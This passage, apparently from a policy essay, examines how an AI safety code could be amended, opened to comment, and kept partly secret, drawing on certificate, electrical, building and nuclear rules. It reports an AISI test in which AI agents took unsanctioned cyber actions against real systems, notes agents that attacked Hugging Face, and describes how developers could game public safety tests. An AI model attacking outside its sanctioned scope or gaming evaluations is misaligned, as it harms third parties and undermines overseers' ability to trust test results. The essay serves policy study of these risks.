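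The evidence from older cases is more mixed. OSHA's rule on ground faults at construction sites took about as long as one edition of the electrical code. Cheit found that private committees kept adjusting their standards while agencies seldom revisited theirs, which supports Mueller and Yoo's argument more for revisions than for first rules.

Mueller and Yoo's point about knowledge is stronger, but it overstates how well developers know their own models. They find it hard to imagine companies being caught off guard by their own advances. Yet OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's cyber capabilities only the night before announcing it in August. A committee also can't use what a developer knows unless the developer shares it.

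Mueller and Yoo concede that standards bodies often recreate the procedures that slow down agencies, because those procedures make the result legitimate. They also warn against writing standards too early. In the 1980s, governments backed a network architecture that a committee had designed in advance, and it lost to the internet's simpler protocols, which engineers had tried out before approving. A private body still has more freedom than an agency to choose a fast procedure, and at least one has done so.

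### How the rules for website certificates change in weeks

When a browser connects to a bank's website, it checks a certificate, a file used to confirm that the site controls the bank's web address. Companies called issuers provide these certificates under rules written by the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary group of issuers and browser makers that has no legal status.

Under the CA/Browser Forum's *Bylaws*, a member can propose a change at any time with the support of two others. Discussion lasts at least seven days and voting exactly seven. Members then usually have 30 days to declare any patents that the change would affect, and if nobody does, the change becomes final. The whole process takes at least a little over six weeks. A change needs two thirds of the issuers who vote and a majority of the browser makers. Outsiders can read the mailing list and, if they sign a patent agreement,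 join the discussion, but they cannot vote.

The group uses this procedure often. Thirteen versions of its rules took effect between July 2025 and June 2026, according to the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*. Most of the changes were small, such as retiring one method of checking who controls a web address.

Issuers need an outside audit before browsers will trust their certificates, as the CA/Browser Forum's *Information for Auditors and Assessors* explains. The forum's *Audit Criteria* specify which audit schemes count. But the forum's rules bind nobody until browser makers adopt and enforce them. On May 30, 2025, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from two issuers, Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, after repeated compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Chrome began showing visitors a full-page warning for such certificates about two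 months later, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025). Older certificates kept working. Google had done much the same to the issuer Entrust in 2024, as CyberInsider's *Google to drop trust for Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock certificates in Chrome* notes.

This power settled a long dispute over how long a certificate should last. In 2019 Google proposed cutting the maximum from 825 days to 398. All seven browser makers voted for the proposal, but it failed because only 11 of the 31 issuers who took sides did (CA/Browser Forum, *Ballot SC022v2*, 2019). Entrust voted no, and Bailey (2019) gave its reasons in *Ballot SC22*, including a poll by another issuer, DigiCert, in which 81% of the customers who responded opposed the change. About 70% of them replaced their certificates entirely by hand.

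Six months later, Apple announced that its devices would apply the 398-day limit anyway, to certificates issued from that September (Wilson, 2020, *About upcoming limits on trusted certificates*). A Mozilla employee replied that she would have preferred an agreement in the group, but that "the ball is already rolling". The group later added the same limit to its own rules.

The next cut went more smoothly. Apple showed members a draft in October 2024, according to Sectigo's *Apple proposes 47-day SSL/TLS certificate lifespans by 2029*. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) records that issuers approved it on April 11, 2025, by 25 votes to none with five abstentions, and that all four browser makers agreed. The maximum certificate lifespan fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The text changed within seven months of the first draft,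 but the full requirement takes effect almost four and a half years after that draft, because people need time to adapt to a change that affects most of the web.

The proposal's reasons for early expiry apply well to AI. A certificate describes the facts on the day of issue, and those facts are more likely to have changed the older it gets. Cancelling a bad certificate is unreliable because issuers do not always act in time and browsers cannot always reach the lists of cancelled ones, but an expiry date takes effect without anyone having to act. If a laboratory certified an AI model for six months, the certificate would then lapse without the laboratory having to prove that it had become misleading.

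### What an AI code could copy

The certificate group is fast partly because it has few voters. Only 34 organisations took part in the 2025 vote, and an AI code might not have many more voters. The group also changes one provision at a time, so a dispute over one rule does not hold up the rest.

Other advantages would be harder to reproduce. Issuers must run an automated check on every certificate before issuing it, and outsiders can spot many violations in public logs, but no automated check can show that an AI model is safe. Browser makers can also reject an issuer through a software update. The closest equivalents for AI are the cloud companies that host models, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon also develop them. The certificate group makes a company that qualifies as both an issuer and a browser maker choose one category to vote in, but the company still has interests in both.

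The group also moves faster because it gives no vote to website owners, who do much of the work when certificates expire sooner. ANSI requires a standards body to consider at least three categories of interest, so for an AI code to get ANSI's approval, its votes could not be divided only between developers and cloud companies.

Building standards show that a more balanced body can at least eliminate the wait for a deadline, which averages 18 months in a three-year cycle. ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, keeps its energy standard for larger buildings under continuous maintenance, so anyone can propose a change at any time. The society publishes approved changes as addenda and gathers them into a new edition every three years. Drafting still takes time, each addendum still goes through public review, and a state that has adopted a dated edition does not get the addenda automatically.

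Web developers have gone furthest in speeding up amendments. HTML, the language of web pages, is now a "living standard" with no numbered editions. Its editors change the text, often several times a week, whenever a proposal has enough support from browser makers and someone has written tests for it. A mistake usually does little harm because the editors can reverse it. An AI code would need dated versions, because an auditor could not certify a model against a text that might change the next day. But it could copy the rule that nothing goes into the text without a working test, which would also guard against standardising too early.

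### One AI amendment on three clocks

AISI's July test, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real software project, shows how the different speeds would affect an actual rule. The institute had turned off some safety filters and given the models access to the open internet. It found 19 cases in which Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned action, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported the disclosure on August 6.

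The early accounts had enough detail for someone to propose a rule the same day. Cyber Daily reported that the testers had set some tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. The testers had also assumed that they did not need to tell a safety-trained model to leave real people alone. The rule could have required testers to check, before a hacking test, that each task has a solution and to tell the model which systems and people are off limits.

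On the electrical code's timetable, the proposal would have missed the April 2026 deadline and gone into the edition due in about September 2031. A typical state would start enforcing it in mid-2034, nearly eight years after the test.

The same rule could have taken effect as an emergency amendment between early November and early December 2026, if three quarters of the voting members agreed that it was urgent. That would have been fast enough to protect later tests, but it would have settled the wording before anyone had studied the incident properly. AISI published its investigation on October 23. It found that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real person. This casts doubt on any rule that relies mainly on instructions, though it doesn't prove that a direct prohibition would fail.

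A quarterly committee would have taken the proposal at the end of September and published a rule around January 1, 2027. It could have read the October findings while drafting and added a stronger measure, such as blocking all connections except those the test needs. Using both schedules would probably have been best, with a temporary rule in the autumn and a better one in January.

### A code in layers

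These differences suggest dividing the code by how quickly each part goes out of date. The table shows how the rule from AISI's test might fit.

| Layer | How often it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Duties in law | Rarely | A tester must protect people and systems outside the test |
| Code | Yearly | Check each task, block unnecessary connections and have someone watch the test |
| Test annexes | Quarterly | Which simulated networks to use, and which scores require extra safeguards |
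| Emergency amendments | Within weeks | Stop a particular kind of test until testers have fixed a fault |

The law would set general duties, and the lower layers would define what those duties meant in practice for developers and auditors. If the committee fell behind, a regulator could still enforce the legal duties.

Revising an AI safety code every year looks difficult but possible. The electrical code's current timetable gives the public 98 days to respond after the deadline for proposals and leaves 740 days for everything else. A yearly code that kept those 98 days would have 267 days for the rest, so the committee would have to work almost three times as fast. The experts behind the EU's Code of Practice managed a similar pace, though they did not have to win a vote. Volunteers with other jobs probably could not keep up that pace every year, so a yearly code would need paid drafters.

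Quarterly annexes would give a small technical group a lot of power, because raising the score that triggers a safeguard can weaken the code as much as deleting the safeguard. One protection would be to let the group tighten a test at once but loosen it only in the yearly revision, when the full committee votes. The group could also tighten a test to shut out a competitor, so a stricter test could lapse after a year unless the committee confirmed it.

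The adoption procedure for cribs would be too slow here, because a quarterly committee would issue two more annexes during the 180-day wait. A statute could instead give an agency two weeks to reject an annex and a few days to reject an emergency amendment. Unless the agency had staff who could judge a hacking test in that time, its approval would become automatic and the private group would in effect be making law.

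Expiry dates would apply to tests as well as certificates. If each annex expired after six months and the committee had not replaced it, laboratories could issue no new certificates under it. Expiry would stop developers from relying on an obsolete test, but it would also let a minority on the committee halt releases by refusing to agree on a replacement. The regulator would therefore need the power to set an interim test.

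Since December 2025, the certificate group has also required issuers to have a tested plan for cancelling and replacing many certificates at once. AI standards could usefully copy this by requiring developers to show that they can withdraw a model and move customers to another one, so that an emergency amendment does not have to wait for them to work out how.

Mueller and Yoo point out that short comment periods shut out people who lack the resources to respond quickly. A developer can pay someone to follow a yearly code, four annexes and occasional emergencies, but few consumer groups could. Funded seats would help. The yearly revision would also have to reopen every annex and amendment of the past year, so that anyone who missed a two-week window got another chance to comment.

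### Where it would still be too slow

A quarterly test works best if models improve gradually, because a rising score then gives some warning, but sometimes they improve suddenly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on finding and exploiting unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy tasks and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones, though neither model solved any tasks in the top category. The increase was larger on AISI's hardest network, where GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run.

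If an annex had used this network as its danger test, the older model's result would have given no warning. A committee could reduce the problem by tying some duties to events instead of dates. For example, the code could require developers to test a model several times during training and stop if a score rose sharply. If a model passed the hardest test available, the code could require the developer to assume the model was dangerous until a harder test existed. Developers would object that this punishes them for the committee's failure to write a better test, but they are also the people most able to help write one.

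Models still in development inside a laboratory are an even harder case. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI could not rule out that it was at the "Critical" level. According to OpenAI, a model at that level could, for instance, find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Such a model is dangerous as soon as it exists, because a thief could copy it or it could act like the agents that attacked Hugging Face. A certificate required only before release would therefore come too late.

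Ball's approach of regulating the company could bring internal models under the code. But the committee would still learn about a new ability only when the developer reported it, voluntarily or because it had to, and could not start an emergency amendment before then. For the first days or weeks, only rules written earlier, for a danger nobody had yet seen, could apply. Those rules could require the developer to restrict access to the model, stop using it for further research and tell the regulator within a day.

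## What can be settled in public

A regulator that hears about a model's dangerous new ability within a day can't simply publish the report and invite amendments, because the report may explain how to use the ability. The electrical code's committees rarely have this problem, because reading how a pool light killed a swimmer doesn't make anyone more dangerous.

People call the electrical code open because anyone may read the drafts, propose changes, see the committee's reasons and appeal. A code for frontier models could grant some of these rights in full and limit others. For example, an outsider can propose a rule about pathogens without seeing secret test results, although the proposal will probably be worse without them.

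### What openness adds

Readers find mistakes that drafters miss. An employee of a chemical company spotted a wrong cross-reference in the electrical code's grounding rules, and readers of Anthropic's safety framework noticed that one of its thresholds could be read two ways.

An open process also leaves a record of the reasons for changes. An NFPA video shows users how to research a change in the 2026 code through the drafts, committee statements and public inputs, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *NFPA explains how 2026 NEC draft changes can be traced and reviewed*. An inspector can use the record to work out what an unclear rule is for, and an opponent can use it in an appeal. The companies that fought the car charger rule argued that the panel had never justified it, which would have been hard to show if the panel had kept its reasons secret.

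People may also accept a costly rule more readily if they can see how it was made. Austin, who objects that the public has no part in decisions about AI, cites a poll in which 57% of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation. But an organization that invites comments does not have to follow them. The International Code Council ended the officials' vote on its energy code even though most commenters opposed the plan.

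### Who comments, and what changes

The electrical code's totals of comments and revisions don't show how many commenters got what they asked for. Studies of federal rulemaking come closer to showing this. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, take comments and respond to all the significant ones, according to the blog Notice & Comment.

In *DOCKET*, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies since 2016 and used language models to match them to particular provisions and replies. About 30% of the comments showed specialist knowledge, as did nearly one in ten of those from individuals. Companies wrote most often about costs, law firms about legal authority, and labor unions about safety. A committee that heard only from companies would miss much of what the other groups know.

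Agencies accepted 25% of the comments they answered and partly accepted another 11%. When a comment concerned a provision that the agency then modified, the agency borrowed the comment's wording 11% of the time. It did so 26% of the time for provisions that it added.

Other studies suggest that many of the changes are minor. *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules. Requests to clarify the wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests for substantive changes much less often. Love's study of 854 federal rules, as summarised in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

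It is also hard to tell whether a comment caused a change. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied Environmental Protection Agency rules. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 52% of the rest. But within any single rule the difference could have been due to chance, and most of the revised obligations had drawn no comment at all. Obligations that commenters opposed were no more likely to be revised than those they supported. Comments seem to work better as information than as votes.

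Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 substantive comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Companies submitted 709 of them, more than any other group. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies did. The number of citations is a crude measure, and a developer's best evidence is usually unpublished, but these results suggest that outsiders bring a committee a good deal of research that companies leave out. About 42% of the research articles cited had not yet been peer reviewed, so an AI committee that accepted only peer-reviewed evidence would lose much of what people send it.

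The study provides little evidence about ordinary members of the public, because it left out more than 10,000 very short comments, most of them from individuals.

### Evidence that is dangerous to publish

Suppose a tester finds that a model can help a novice complete a step that usually stops people from making a certain pathogen. Under the electrical code's procedure, the tester would propose a safeguard and submit the supporting data, and the association would publish both. Anyone could then learn which step matters and which model helps with it.

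Biologists faced a similar choice in late 2011, when an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Scientists who needed the details were supposed to get them privately, but nobody set up a workable system in time. The board changed its mind after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full in 2012. A code committee would need a system for sharing secret details privately before it received any.

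Delaying publication works fairly well for software flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for them, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Since 2025 the team has also announced within about a week of reporting a flaw that it has done so. A committee could treat hacking tests the same way, publishing the rule and a short reason at once and the full evidence after maintainers have fixed the software. Most pathogens have no comparable fix, so biological details might have to stay secret for decades.

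Nguyen and colleagues want the limits on disclosure settled before the first dangerous finding. Ratings would be public, fuller findings would go to the developer in confidence, and details of dangerous capabilities would be secret by law. A small group with security clearance would tell testers what the government knows about threats, so that they could design better tests without the government writing them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that national-security secrecy expands when nobody defines it. A code could confine it to a short list, such as working attack code, laboratory instructions and the prompts that produced them.

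Publishing even a rating can help would-be attackers. If a downloadable model is announced to have failed a biology test, they learn which model to keep. This is another reason to test such models before release.

### Tests that developers must not see

Underwriters Laboratories can publish its full test for a wall socket. A manufacturer that reads the test can prepare for it only by making a socket that passes, and that socket will usually be safer.

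Public tests can fail when the product contains software. Volkswagen knew the driving routine that American regulators used to measure emissions, and programmed diesel cars to recognise it and run cleanly only then. University researchers found much higher emissions when they drove the cars on ordinary roads. After the scandal broke in September 2015, the Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests they could not predict.

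If a language model's training data include the questions and answers to a published test, the model may pass by learning those answers without the underlying skill, even if nobody intended this. In 2024 researchers at the company Scale AI wrote new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models scored several points lower on the new problems, though the leading models of the time did about equally well on both.

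A developer taking a safety test has a reason to make its model look harmless. It could train the model to refuse the exact requests in a published test, but the model might still answer those requests when they are reworded. The developer could also remove from the model only the knowledge that a published biology test covers. The held-out tests that Hassabis proposes would make both tactics harder.

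Secret tests have drawbacks too. If a question contains an error, outsiders can't find it, and a developer that fails because of it can't prove that it should have passed. Secrecy is also hard to maintain, because a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record every question. The laboratory would need to run the model on machines the developer cannot monitor, or use each question in only one test.

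School examination boards have long worked under similar constraints. They publish the syllabus, the marking rules and past papers, and keep only the next paper secret. An AI code with quarterly test annexes could release old questions when new ones replace them, except any that are dangerous in themselves. Outsiders could then find errors three months late, rather than not at all.

### Trade secrets

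Developers also keep confidential much of the evidence a committee would want, such as how they trained a model, how their staff use it and how often its filters fail. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a competitor could copy a training method and an attacker could use a list of filter failures. But a company can also call a result confidential because it is embarrassing, and an outsider can't tell which reason applies.

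Since 2016, American chemicals law has generally required companies to justify confidentiality claims, and most claims expire after ten years unless renewed. Companies usually can't use them to hide health and safety studies. An AI code would need a much shorter limit, perhaps a year, because training methods lose their value sooner than chemical formulas do.

The committee could also refuse to consider confidential figures that its own reviewers have not checked. A developer that said a proposed test would cost $50 million would have to show the reviewers its accounts or drop the argument.

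### Comments by the million

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million, and an investigation by New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million were fake (Arbel, 2021). A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, according to Government Technology's *How many 2017 public comments on net neutrality were fake?*. A 19-year-old student produced another 7.7 million, and the rest came from unknown sources.

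Firms hired for the broadband campaign put real people's names and addresses on comments without their consent, while the student, who supported net neutrality, used software to invent names (Nextgov/FCW, *Spamming democracy*, 2023). Checking that each commenter exists would have caught the student's comments but not necessarily the firms'.

Even genuine comments mostly come from organised campaigns, as Judge-Lord shows in *Public Pressure*, and the campaigns are growing. Marcum and Paine (2026) report in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that comments published on the main federal website averaged about 46,000 a year in 2000–2007 and 1.52 million a year in 2016–2025. Until September 2026 the website's own count of submissions was easy to inflate, because a form asked how many people a comment represented and accepted any number up to 999,999. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*,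 Marcum and Haddad (2026) describe testing this on one proposal, where the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day.

Recent campaigns use AI, though it is often unclear how. In June 2025 Southern California's air quality board voted 7–5 against charging fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. More than 20,000 emails opposing the fees had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform. The agency contacted a small sample of the senders, and three of the five who replied knew nothing about the messages, according to Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026) reports that the agency's executive director got an email thanking him for his "opposition".

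Five replies are too few to estimate how many of the emails were fake. The consultant behind the campaign said it had helped residents voice real concerns about cost, and that almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules. A federal prosecutor had also threatened to sue. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced the vote, but nobody can say whether they changed the outcome.

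A code committee that counts arguments instead of comments is less vulnerable to fake supporters. Federal law similarly doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. But a committee that has to answer every objection still has to read every comment. If a panel of 21 divided 20,000 comments equally and spent five minutes on each, every member would have about 80 hours of reading, which would take up most of a two-week comment window.

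Agencies handle form letters with software that groups similar texts. But AI can write thousands of comments that make the same argument in different words, and Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking* suggests that this could appeal to people who want to slow a rule down. A developer facing an expensive new test would have the motive and the means to do this.

Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report that some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026), a bill, would have agencies label mass comments and verify, as far as possible, that a human submitted each comment. Agencies could publish one sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. Labeling seems sensible, but screening by author is harder to defend, because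 a comment that an electrician wrote with a chatbot can still describe a real hazard.

Committees could use AI to sort the comments. Lee (2026) reports in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention already uses it to judge whether a commenter supports a proposed rule. This is legally risky because an agency must explain its reasoning, and it usually can't explain how the software reached a conclusion.

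Spangher and colleagues also found a bias when they asked models to comment on 558 sets of proposed rules and compared the results with people's comments. Most of the models agreed more with government commenters than with any other group, and least with labor unions. Of the points GPT-5 mini made, 60% were about procedure, compared with 16% of the points people made. Under 1% of its points drew on experience, compared with 6% of people's. Newer models may do better. But the accident reports that led to electrical rules were largely accounts of experience, and a summary that dropped such accounts would leave out some of the best evidence.

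A safer arrangement would have software group the comments and publish a list of the arguments it found. Anyone whose point was missing could say so, and the committee would answer each argument once, however many people had made it.

### How nuclear security divides its rules

American nuclear power plants already operate under rules that are partly secret. In a public regulation, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires each plant to be able to resist well-trained attackers who are willing to die and who may have automatic weapons, a vehicle bomb and help from an insider. The commission keeps the number of attackers and the details of their weapons secret. A mock attack force tests each plant at least every three years, and the commission reports the results to Congress in public and secret versions.

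Outsiders can still contest the public part. In 2004 a campaign group petitioned the commission to assume as many attackers as there were on September 11, 2001, and to require shields against aircraft. The commission took public comments, declined to require plants to defend against air attack, and explained why. Public Citizen and others sued, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

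The secret part has worked less well. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, examined how the commission had updated its assumptions about attackers. Staff had removed some weapons from their draft after the nuclear industry objected. Officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but the auditors thought the process at least appeared to depend on what the industry was willing to defend against. Companies could comment on the secret draft because they had to carry it out, but their critics could not see it.

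An AI code would have the same weakness if developers' staff were the only committee members allowed to see dangerous results. Each interest on the committee, including the public, should therefore have representatives among the cleared reviewers. The reviewers would tell the full committee whether the evidence supported a rule, how certain the evidence was, and whether any of them disagreed. The other members would still have to vote partly on trust. An appeal would need at least one cleared judge who had not worked on the rule.

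### Which parts could be open

Some decisions in a code need no secret evidence, such as how long to delay a useful model to reduce the risk of an epidemic. Experts can estimate the risk, but they have no special authority to say how much of it other people should accept. A citizens' panel could hear both sides in public and advise on how cautious the code should be. Belgium held a similar panel on AI in early 2024, with 60 randomly chosen residents meeting over several weekends. A panel would be far too slow for quarterly tests, so it would fit best before a major revision. Whoever wrote its briefing papers would have a lot of influence. The committee should have to respond to the panel's advice in writing.

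The table gives a possible division of the whole code.

| Part of the code | Open to everyone | Open only to cleared reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Duties and procedures, such as sealing off test machines | Full text, proposals, reasons and votes | Nothing |
| Acceptable risk | Full debate and the panel's advice | Nothing |
| Tests | Purpose, scoring rules, passing score and old questions | Current questions, and old ones that are dangerous |
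| Evidence for a rule | The finding, its uncertainty and any dissent | Attack code and laboratory instructions |
| Developers' records | A summary, with a reason for each omission | The records |
| Certificates | Hazards covered, result and expiry date | Details of a weakness until the developer fixes it |

Most of the rules that would have prevented the accidents of 2026 fall in the first row. People can debate whether a test machine should have a route to the internet without seeing an exploit. The secret column matters most for biological weapons, where outsiders would have to rely on the reviewers.

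Whoever decides what is kept from the public could hide a weak rule by calling its evidence dangerous. So the person who wants secrecy should have to justify it, and the committee should publish a list of everything it has withheld, with a reason and an expiry date for each item. An outsider could then challenge an entry without knowing what it contains, and someone who works for neither the developers nor the intelligence agencies would hear the challenge.
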